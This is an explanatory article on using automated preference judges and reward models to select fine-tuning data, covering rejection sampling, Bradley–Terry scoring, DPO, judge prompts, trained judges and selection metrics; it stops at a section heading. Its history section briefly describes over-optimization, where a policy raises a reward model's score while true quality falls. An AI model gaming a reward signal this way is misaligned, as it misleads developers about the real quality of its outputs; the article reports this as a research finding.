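# Automated preference judges for selecting training data before fine-tuning

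## What it means to select training data with a preference judge

A language model turns a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, into text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Language models now generate many of those examples. A developer samples several outputs, called candidates, for the same prompt, has an automated judge compare them, and fine-tunes only on those the judge ranks highest. A judge is any automated system that indicates which of two candidates is better, or how good a single candidate is. Researchers usually call the practice rejection sampling, a term from statistics, or best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates per prompt.

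### Why developers do not train on everything

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs. For each example, training reduces −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the example output y after the prompt x. This quantity doesn't measure the quality of y. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study of Reddit summaries, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that SFT treats an invented fact the same as a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor examples as well as good ones.

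Their examples were summaries written by people. The case for selecting is even stronger when the examples are a model's own outputs. These samples already occur in the proportions that the model assigns to them, so SFT on all of them does not push the model in any direction on average. If a judge discards some of them, SFT pushes the model toward the outputs that the judge keeps.

Selection helps only if the candidates differ in quality and the judge can detect the difference. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, gives some idea of how much candidates differ. Meta's researchers drew up to 100 outputs per prompt and scored them with a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to give each output a number. As they drew more samples, the highest score rose while the median stayed the same, and they interpreted the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning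 on the best output. But the gap is measured in the reward model's own scores, so part of it may come from outputs that score higher without being better.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026), Lambert argues that people and AI models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert offers this as an intuition about why preference data work so well. A developer has to test whether it holds for a particular judge on particular prompts.

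### The pipeline, step by step

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, which can come from anywhere. Lambert describes reusing the prompts from an earlier round of SFT as the simplest choice, with some risk of overfitting, where the model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. The developer then samples eight answers to each prompt from the model, with enough randomness that the answers differ, which gives 8,000 candidates.

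Sampling eight outputs per prompt is ordinary. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of models that reorder lists of items, also samples eight. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a later generation, gives a typical range of 10 to 30. The reranking study uses no preference judge, because a program can check whether an output puts the right item first. The study keeps the first output that passes, if any does. Developers need a judge for prompts where no such check exists, such as a request for advice or for a summary of a long email.

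The eight candidates for each prompt form 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2), so a judge that compares every pair must make 28,000 comparisons across the 1,000 prompts. Judges tend to favour an output because of where it appears, a fault known as position bias, so a careful developer shows each pair in both orders. That makes 56,000 votes, where a vote is one verdict by one judge on one pair in one order. A judge that scores candidates one at a time needs only 8,000 verdicts.

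The developer uses the votes or scores to rank the eight candidates for each prompt, in the simplest case by counting wins. Keeping the top candidate for every prompt yields 1,000 training examples and discards 7,000 outputs. The developer can instead pool all the candidates and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four candidates each, the top five candidates include two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, so the fifth prompt drops out of the training data. The developer can also keep two candidates per prompt, one chosen and one rejected, as a single training example called a preference pair.

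Fine-tuning on the selected data completes the round, and many developers then start again with the improved model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out such a loop in a few lines of code and adds a threshold that excludes a prompt when even its best candidate scores too low. Without the threshold, a prompt with eight bad answers would still add one of them to the training data.

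### Kinds of judge

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes two settings for a language model judge. In direct assessment, the model gives one response an absolute score, also called a pointwise score. In pairwise comparison, the model receives an instruction with two responses and selects one. A judge that compares responses this way is a pairwise preference classifier, and some versions return the probability that the first response is better instead of a choice.

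Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments than pairwise comparison, as the counts above show, but each judgment is harder to make. In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a related problem with automated judges: coarse pointwise scores left most pairs of candidates tied, which doesn't help a developer choose between them.

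A developer can train a judge or prompt an existing language model to act as one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed that a large language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. The prompt for a few-shot judge contains several pairs with the correct verdicts, followed by the new pair to compare. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) uses such a judge to collect training data. The judge is a small base model, which needs the worked examples because it has not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers restrict the form of its replies so that every reply contains a readable choice. They show it two candidates at a time, reasoning that larger groups would probably worsen the judgments of such a small model.

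The trained alternative is the reward model. It learns from pairs of outputs with known verdicts, but once trained it gives each output a separate, pointwise score. A formula from the statistics of contests links the comparisons to the scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that item i beats item j is

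P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If one candidate has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the first should win 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of their comparisons. Strengths of 30 and 10 give the same 75%, because only the ratio counts. Statisticians mostly use the formula in reverse, to estimate the strengths that best fit a record of wins and losses. A developer can rank eight candidates from their votes in the same way.

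Reward models use the formula in another notation. Each strength is p = e^r, where r is the score, so the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Scores of 2.1 and 1.0 differ by 1.1, which again gives a probability of about 75%. To train the reward model, a developer takes pairs with a chosen and a rejected output and adjusts the model to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which raises the chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's.

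The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma: two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply identical preferences. Preference labels therefore show how candidates for one prompt compare with each other, but not whether a 0.7 on one prompt is as good as a 0.7 on another. Picking the top candidate for each prompt relies on comparisons the labels cover, while pooling all 8,000 candidates and keeping the highest scores relies partly on comparisons between prompts, which the labels do not settle.

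### Training on preference pairs

SFT on the top candidate makes no use of the rejected ones beyond leaving them out. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, learns from both members of a preference pair. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and it measures both against a frozen copy of the model from before the training. For one pair, with y_c the chosen output and y_r the rejected one, the loss is

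loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model near that copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the margin between the two logarithms, so it would also fall if both outputs became less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability fell by a larger factor.

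The quantity inside σ is a difference between two scores, as in the loss of a reward model, so DPO in effect uses the language model as its own reward model and needs no separate one during training. Each pair still needs a label showing which output is the chosen one. People provide these labels in the original outline, and the judge provides them in the pipeline above. The judge's mistakes can matter a good deal, because DPO makes larger updates on pairs where the model in training currently disagrees with the label. If the judge mislabels a pair that the model ranks correctly, DPO therefore makes a larger update in the wrong direction.

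### The same judge in other uses

A judge that selects training data can also pick an answer for a user. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, then had it produce several answers and used a reward model to choose among them. People preferred the chosen answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. This selection left the model unchanged, so a developer using it must generate extra samples for every question, whereas selection before training requires generating them only once. In the code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, both versions score the candidates and take the highest, but one returns it to the user while the other adds it to a training set.

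In reinforcement learning, the judge scores outputs during training. The model produces an output, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards higher scores before the next output is generated. *Llama 2* compares this with rejection sampling in terms of breadth and depth. Its rejection sampling has more breadth because it generates many outputs per prompt, all from one fixed version of the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, has more depth because it generates only one output per prompt, but each step uses the model as updated by the previous step. Meta's researchers add that the difference is smaller when rejection sampling is repeated over several rounds.

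For the developer, the main practical difference is that selection produces a finished dataset before any training begins. People can read it, check a sample of the verdicts and remove examples that look wrong. Selection and reinforcement learning also differ in the computing time they need for judging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. In selection, a developer can collect the 56,000 votes once and reuse them for every later training run on the same candidates.

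### A short history

The method grew out of work with human judges. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to pick the best of four outputs, trained a reward model on the choices, and used that model for reinforcement learning. They collected 60,000 comparisons for summarization. The choices were noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers themselves agreed on the best output only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

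In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 pairwise comparisons of summaries. They tested their reward models with best-of-n selection, taking the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries and asking people how good the winners were. In their reinforcement-learning runs, they also found over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. People at first preferred the optimized summaries, but under strong optimization the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences.

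By 2022 researchers were training models on outputs chosen by best-of-n selection. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had a model revise its summaries using written human feedback, then fine-tuned on a selection of the revisions. With only 100 pieces of feedback, this produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time (±5 points). *Llama 2* applied the idea to a general chat model the following year. Meta used rejection sampling alone for the first several versions after SFT, and trained the smaller models on outputs selected from the largest.

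In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback to label harmlessness. They gave a language model a few worked examples, followed by a conversation, a written principle and two responses marked A and B. The probabilities the model assigned to the two letters became the label. The researchers made 182,831 comparisons this way and used them to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, so the labels did not select training examples directly. The same few-shot question can also be used to select examples directly, as in *Learning from Saturated Data*.

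Current pipelines often combine rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026) applies SFT on rejection-sampled outputs and then DPO, with 28,747 preference pairs for its 8-billion-parameter model.

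## Building the judge

A developer can write a judging prompt in an afternoon, or spend weeks collecting labels and training a dedicated model. It makes sense to start with the prompt, because the developer can first use the labelled comparisons needed for training to test whether the prompted judge is good enough.

### A prompt with criteria

The quickest judge to build is an existing language model with a zero-shot prompt, which gives instructions but no worked examples. *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a study of judges written as short programs, includes a typical prompt that asks which of two responses "better serves the user's needs" and requests an A or a B with a justification. This kind of prompt needs no labels and only one call per verdict, but it doesn't define "better", so the standard depends on the model.

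Written criteria help a judge most where quality depends on rules. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested small models from the open Qwen3 family on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs in which the better response is labeled. Adding a rubric, a structured list of points to check, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on safety pairs from 84.2% to 95.3%. The safety rubrics listed what a correct refusal contains and penalized refusals of harmless requests. On reasoning pairs, rubrics added only 1.5 points.

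The developer also decides how much of each candidate the judge sees. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, accuracy fell when the researchers stripped comments from the code. Judges did best on average when they read the whole response, including the explanation around the code.

With a strong current model, a plain prompt may be enough for most items. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested several models on classifying answers as accurate or inaccurate. With the base prompt, they were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% of the time on ambiguous items, which accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. Selecting training data is likely to involve many hard cases, because one model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. A more elaborate judge is worth its extra cost only if it compares these similar responses more accurately.

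### Worked examples in the prompt

A complete few-shot prompt for choosing between two summaries of an email could look like this:

```
Compare two summaries of the same email and choose the one that
serves a busy reader better. Check these points in order:
1. Everything in the summary is true of the email.
2. The summary includes whatever the reader has to do, and by when.
3. The summary leaves out what the reader does not need.
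Ignore length and which summary comes first.
```

EXAMPLE 1
Email: The lift will be out of service on Tuesday from 9 to 12.
Please use the east stairs. Deliveries go to the loading bay as usual.
Summary A: The lift is closed on Tuesday morning. Use the east stairs.
Summary B: The lift is closed all day on Tuesday. Use the east stairs,
and send deliveries to the loading bay.
Better summary: A

EXAMPLE 2
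Email: Thanks for the draft. I liked the second chapter most. Could
you return the signed contract by Friday? The printer is waiting for it.
Summary A: The editor liked the draft.
Summary B: The editor liked the draft and needs the signed contract
by Friday.
Better summary: B

EXAMPLE 3
Email: The budget meeting has moved from Room 4 to Room 9. It still
starts at 2 pm. Please bring last year's figures.
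Summary A: The 2 pm budget meeting is now in Room 9. Bring last
year's figures.
Summary B: The budget meeting has moved to another room.
Better summary: A

EXAMPLE 4
Email: The pool reopens on 3 May. Members can book lanes online from
Monday. Prices have not changed.
Summary A: The pool reopens on Monday, and members can book lanes
online at the same prices as before.
Summary B: The pool reopens on 3 May. Lane booking starts on Monday.
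Better summary: B

NEW PAIR
Email: {email}
Summary A: {first candidate}
Summary B: {second candidate}
Better summary:
```

The four examples cover every combination of the winner's position and length. Summary A wins once as the shorter text and once as the longer one, and so does summary B. If the longer summary won every time, the model might learn that pattern instead of the criteria. Random examples can contain such patterns by chance. When the order of the summaries is random in each of four examples, the same letter wins all four one time in eight. The prompt stops just before the verdict so that the model's next token is the verdict.

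Few-shot prompting helps base models and suits preferences that are easier to show than to describe. A developer needs only a handful of comparisons, but their labels must be correct, and the comparisons must stay out of any set later used to test the judge. The main drawback is a longer prompt for every vote.

### Reading a probability instead of a letter

A written verdict of "A" looks the same whether the model was nearly certain or close to undecided. Before it produces the letter, however, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer can read the two that matter:

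P(A is better) = p("A") / (p("A") + p("B"))

If the model gives 0.54 to "A", 0.36 to "B" and the rest to other tokens, the score for "A" is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. *Constitutional AI* used the probabilities of two letters this way to produce its labels. The calculation requires a model whose owner exposes token probabilities, but no extra labels or text. It suits developers who want to discard near-ties or average over several prompts. The judge may not be right 60% of the time when the score is 0.60, so the developer has to check this against labelled pairs.

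The method works less well for a judge that writes out its reasoning first. That reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model states it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. To measure uncertainty, a developer can instead sample several complete judgments and count how many favor each side.

### Scheurer's judge and the longest summary

An early data-selection judge applied the same kind of probability to one candidate at a time. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) built on the 2022 study in which a model revised its summaries using written human feedback. Hired annotators read a model's summary of a Reddit post and described the summary's most important shortcoming. An early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 then wrote five refinements, new summaries meant to fix that shortcoming.

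The same model judged the refinements. The researchers asked it whether each new summary incorporated the feedback, and calculated a score by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Because language models are sensitive to wording, a co-author who had not yet worked on the project wrote five versions of the question, two of which asked for "True" or "False" instead. The researchers averaged the five scores for each refinement and kept the one with the highest average.

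To test this judge, human evaluators ranked refinements for a development set of 200 posts. The researchers then calculated how often each method's choice beat a randomly chosen refinement, counting ties as half a win.

| Selection method | Wins over random choice |
|---|---|
| Longest refinement | 65.0% ± 2.7 |
| Reward model (13 billion parameters, 5,000 comparisons) | 63.3% ± 2.7 |
| Reward model (GPT-3, 5,000 comparisons) | 61.8% ± 2.9 |
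| Ensemble of five yes/no prompts | 56.0% ± 3.0 |
| Single yes/no prompts | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| Embedding similarity to the feedback | 48.3% ± 3.0 |

Embedding similarity picks the refinement whose numerical representation is closest to that of the feedback. It worked in the 2022 study, where the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and often described what the summary should include. It failed on the more varied feedback from 31 annotators. The ensemble did better than chance, but picking the longest refinement, which requires no model, did better still.

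The ensemble still improved the data somewhat. On a separate set of posts, evaluators preferred its chosen refinements to the original summaries 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% for refinements picked at random. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 5,000 chosen refinements. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time (±1.7). The figure was 28.9% after fine-tuning on human-written summaries, 27.3% after fine-tuning on the original model summaries, and 22.5% for the model that wrote those originals. With only 100 training examples, fine-tuning on refinements and fine-tuning on the original summaries both gave 19.6%.

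These percentages are lower than the 51% in the 2022 study, but the human summaries used for comparison were better. Evaluators preferred the annotators' new summaries to the older Reddit ones 72% of the time. When the researchers had the fine-tuned model write 64 summaries per post and used the 13-billion-parameter reward model to pick one, the win rate reached 50.8%. They did not fine-tune a model on randomly chosen refinements, so the experiment can't show how much the judge contributed to the trained model and how much the human feedback did.

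The length result has a plausible explanation. The original summaries averaged 29 tokens (short pieces of text) against a limit of 48, and 77% of the feedback was about missing content. A longer refinement therefore had a good chance of including what the annotator had asked for, while the limit left little room for unnecessary text. Without such a limit, the same rule could fill the training set with padding.

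Anyone choosing a judge should therefore test a length rule on the same human rankings. If the judge scores lower, the developer has paid for a model that selects worse than a word count. If it scores only slightly higher, it may have learned little more than length, and testing it on pairs of roughly equal length will show whether it can detect anything else. The two trained reward models' results are too close to the length rule's to show whether the models detect anything besides length.

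### Letting the judge reason first

A developer can also ask the judge to work through the comparison before giving a verdict, or turn on a model's built-in reasoning mode. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared this with other prompt additions. The table shows its results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The means cover all four RewardBench categories, including easy chat.

| Addition to the plain prompt | Mean accuracy | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Relative compute |
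|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Three examples | 82.2% | 65.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% | 3.7 |
| Seven examples | 83.6% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 85.3% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning mode | 89.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Every addition helped on average, and reasoning helped most. Adding seven examples gave less than half the gain of reasoning and used more than four times as much compute. The 56,000 votes in the earlier example would take as much compute as about 457,000 plain votes with seven examples, or about 102,000 with reasoning. The practical difference is smaller, because serving software can often store the computation for examples that every prompt shares, and a reasoning judge has to write its text one token at a time, which takes longer than the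 count of operations suggests.

Reference answers came second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the judge, wrote one for each prompt, and the compute figure appears to exclude this step. A selection run would need only one reference per prompt, since the same reference can be used in every comparison between that prompt's candidates. But a developer who can get answers this good should also consider training on them directly.

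The smallest model in the study, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored worse than guessing (below 50%) on hard chat and safety, even with reasoning. Seven examples raised its safety score from 47.8% to 58.0%, while reasoning added almost nothing. A very small judge may therefore gain more from examples than from reasoning, although using a larger judge would help more.

Larger models can also gain from explaining first. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The prompt told the model to explain the topic to a beginner and look for gaps in the explanation before answering. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.0%. Taking the majority of ten such judgments raised it to 77.7%, and adding a call to criticise the ten raised it to 78.6%, or about three more pairs. In a pilot on 50 pairs,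 the teaching prompt beat three alternatives, including a plain instruction to think step by step, by 3 to 7 points. The wording of the instruction therefore seems to matter, though 50 pairs is a small sample.

More recent evidence suggests that extra reasoning effort soon stops improving accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, models scored 96.5% at their default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. On ambiguous items, they scored 64.2% at default effort and 64.5% at low effort. Individual models differed, however, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.2% on ambiguous items at default effort but 63.8% at low effort. Adding a long block of in-context material raised accuracy on ambiguous items from 61.8% to 66.3%, but lowered it from 98.1% to 93.6% on items in the benchmark's near-agreement group.

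A reasonable starting point is a capable model with written criteria and a modest amount of reasoning. Examples are worth adding if they improve the judge's accuracy on the developer's own labelled pairs. Whether the judge should write its critique before or after its verdict also needs testing.

### Training a classifier or a reward model

A developer can train a judge with a few thousand labelled comparisons. The usual method replaces a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that returns a single number. That number is the probability that the first candidate in a pair is preferred if the judge is a pairwise classifier, or one candidate's score if it is a reward model.

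The Bradley–Terry formula restricts the verdicts a reward model can give. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, illustrate this with three outputs. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, and 3.5 / 4.5 = 0.778). A pairwise classifier can return any probability for A against C, even one below 0.5. This freedom helps if people weigh different qualities in different pairs, but the developer may have to reconcile contradictory verdicts.

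Reward models and pairwise classifiers can perform alike. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained both on the same human preferences. On creative writing, the reward model was right 69.4% of the time and the pairwise classifier 69.2%; on mathematics and code, they also differed by 0.2 points. Such results favour the reward model for large selection runs because it needs far fewer passes. A pairwise classifier makes more sense when there are few candidates per prompt, or when a test shows that it separates close candidates better.

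Most of the effort in building a judge goes into collecting labels. In experiments by Scheurer and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter reward model predicted human choices 53.4% of the time after training on 100 comparisons, 67.2% after 1,000 and 73.4% after 5,000. Annotators took about a minute per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons take roughly 85 hours. Labels from a similar task are a poor substitute. When trained instead on 90,000 comparisons from the earlier OpenAI summarization dataset, the model reached only 68.6% on the new data.

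### Training a judge that writes its reasons

A trained generative judge keeps the language model's architecture intact and learns to write an explanation followed by a verdict. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) outlines the common recipes. The developer starts with pairs whose correct verdict is known, samples written judgments from a model, and sorts them by whether they reach that verdict. SFT trains on the correct judgments, and DPO trains on preference pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for each correct verdict, without prepared judgments. The first two recipes therefore apply data selection to the judge's own training.

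Ye and colleagues used the DPO version to build a judge called Con-J. Training it requires existing human preference labels, but nobody has to write example judgments for it to imitate. The researchers sampled eight judgments per pair from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Sometimes all eight chose the same answer, so they also told the model which answer to favour, once correctly and once incorrectly, to get both a correct and an incorrect judgment. They then trained the model with DPO and a small amount of SFT.

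| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| SFT on correct judgments only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Reward model, same labels | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |

Con-J's clear advantage over the reward model was in creative writing. SFT alone barely helped. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a judgment that answer 1 has logical errors uses nearly the same words as a judgment that answer 2 does, so a model can learn to imitate the wording without learning to tell which judgment is correct.

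Written reasons also gave some protection against bias in the labels. To test this, the researchers trained judges on mathematics data in which the preferred answer had been made wordier. When the better answer was the shorter one, Con-J was right 58.7% of the time, against 47.1% for a version trained without reasons. But the reasons do not reliably show how the judge decided. As training improved Con-J's verdicts, its explanations agreed with them less often.

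### Training without new human labels

A developer who has no preference labels can have a model produce pairs in which one answer is worse by design. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a model answer 20,582 user instructions. For each one, the model then wrote a slightly different instruction and a good answer to that. The second answer reads well but responds to the wrong request, so it serves as the worse of the pair.

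The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, learned from these pairs in rounds. In each round the researchers sampled 15 judgments per pair, kept one that favoured the intended winner, and discarded the pair if none did. They fine-tuned the original Llama model on the kept judgments and used the result to generate judgments for the next round. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, reached 85.6%.

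SFT alone worked here, so its failure in the Con-J experiment is not a general rule. Accuracy on hard chat rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but on MT-Bench, where human judgments determine the correct verdicts, agreement only rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. Training on answers to the wrong question makes a judge better at spotting answers that miss the point, but it helped much less with choosing between two answers that both address the request, which is often the choice people face.

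*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. For image descriptions, the model produced the worse answer by inserting errors, such as a wrong colour or number. For short-answer questions, it produced 16 answers, and the researchers labelled the most common one as preferred and a random different one as rejected. They kept only judgments that were correct whichever answer was shown first. After four rounds, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model had risen from 0.38 to 0.54 on VL-RewardBench, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but below GPT-4o's 0.62. Safety scores on a second benchmark hardly changed, and the training data contained no deliberately harmful answers.

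The researchers also tried using each question's known correct answer in place of the majority answer. But the majority answers produced better judges, by 8.6% and 9.5% on average in the two categories where short answers matter most. This was partly because the judge agreed with majority labels more often, so more examples passed the filter. When the researchers cut the majority set to the same size as the correct-answer set, its lead shrank but did not disappear. Lin and colleagues suggest that a judge may pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, and then learn from those reasons. That could also happen with majority answers, so it does not fully explain the remaining lead. The result shows that consistent answers can replace an answer key for this purpose, but it gives no reason to prefer wrong labels to correct ones.

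### Learning from written feedback

Annotators who compare two answers often write a sentence explaining their choice, and most training methods ignore it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use these explanations to teach the judge which criteria matter. One model plays two roles. The student sees the prompt and the two answers, while the teacher also sees the annotator's explanation. The student writes a judgment, and at each token the training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's:

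loss = average over tokens of KL( student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities )

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the annotator complained that an answer was hard to read, the teacher assigns more probability to words such as "readability" where the judgment lists its criteria. A reward for the final verdict provides no such information about individual words.

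The researchers got better results by leaving out much of this signal. They measured how far the explanation reduced the teacher's uncertainty at each token and dropped the 70% of tokens with the largest reductions. They think the dropped tokens teach the student to repeat one particular phrase, while the rest keep several suitable criteria open. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 82.5% over two benchmarks, compared with 80.2% without dropping any tokens and 80.3% for reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. It gained most on subjective questions, scoring 80.5% on the chat part of one benchmark against 74.1% for reinforcement learning. On one of the two mathematics tests, reinforcement learning scored higher, by 87.4% to 84.2%.

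Hong and colleagues also tested how well the judges select answers. Each judge used a knockout tournament to pick the best of eight answers to each creative-writing prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference answers. The new judge's selections won 63.2% of these comparisons, against 55.6% for the judge trained by reinforcement learning. Human raters might have ranked the judges differently.

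### When a trained judge is worth the cost

Training a judge helps most clearly when the criterion is narrow and there are plenty of examples. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on six yes-or-no criteria, including safety leakage and hallucination. For each labelled answer, a second model wrote a close variant with the opposite label, and a third model checked it. The trained judge averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the "yes" and "no" classes equally. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three larger models given a zero-shot prompt, scored 78.6.

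Ordinary training on the labelled answers reached 87.9, so most of the advantage came from having labels for the exact criterion. The larger models saw no examples of how the criterion was applied, and Gemini still scored higher on the correctness of tool parameters, 92.0 to 89.9. A developer with labelled data should therefore try a few-shot or rubric-based prompt on a strong model before concluding that training is necessary.

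A trained judge can also become outdated as the models it judges improve. Singh and colleagues trained judges on outputs from older, weaker models and tested them on outputs from newer, stronger models, using mathematics problems with known answers. Every judge was less accurate on the stronger outputs. Retraining on newer outputs helped in every case, most of all with DPO. Judges trained on strong outputs had much less trouble with weak ones. The judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training. Repeated rounds of selection create the same conditions, because each round is meant to make the candidates better than those the judge learned from. A developer who trains a judge for use over several rounds should plan to collect new labels during that time.

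## Checking the judge before it selects anything

Before a judge picks any training examples, a developer needs to know whether it chooses better than chance. The usual check pools the candidates from all prompts and measures how closely the judge's scores follow reference labels. A judge can do well on this check and still choose training examples badly.

| Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
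|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Easy question, answer 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard question, answer 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hard question, answer 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95, because the judge scores the answers to the easy question far above those to the hard one. But within each question, the judge scores the worse answer higher, so a developer who keeps the top-scoring answer to each question would keep the worse one both times.

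### Measures of selection

In the formulas below, S is the judge's score for a candidate and O is the candidate's quality according to the gold label, which the test takes as correct. Within-prompt correlation removes the differences between prompts by subtracting each prompt's average first:

r_within = Corr( S − prompt's average S, O − prompt's average O )

In the case above it is −1. Two simpler measures count outcomes:

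top-1 accuracy = prompts where the judge's top candidate is the best one / all prompts

tie rate = same-prompt pairs with equal scores / all same-prompt pairs

If several candidates share the top score, the developer picks one of them at random, so a judge that ties everything has a top-1 accuracy of 25% with four candidates. Recovery measures how much quality the selection gains:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

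Each Q is the average quality of one set of candidates: the judge's picks, a random draw, or the best candidates. A judge scores 0% if it matches random selection, 100% if it picks the best candidates, and below 0% if it does worse than random.

Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the developer chooses at random and gets an average quality of 0.7425. Perfect selection would get 0.90, so the judge provides none of the possible gain of 0.1575.

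Accuracy on pairs is a poor substitute for recovery, as the same candidates show. A judge that swaps the top two gets five of the six pairs right, but it selects the 0.70 candidate, for a recovery of −27%. If a judge instead ranks the 0.90 candidate first and reverses the order of the other three, it gets only three pairs right but recovers 100%. Recovery depends only on the top-ranked candidate, so a developer who builds preference pairs should also check the rejected candidates.

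### A judge with a respectable correlation

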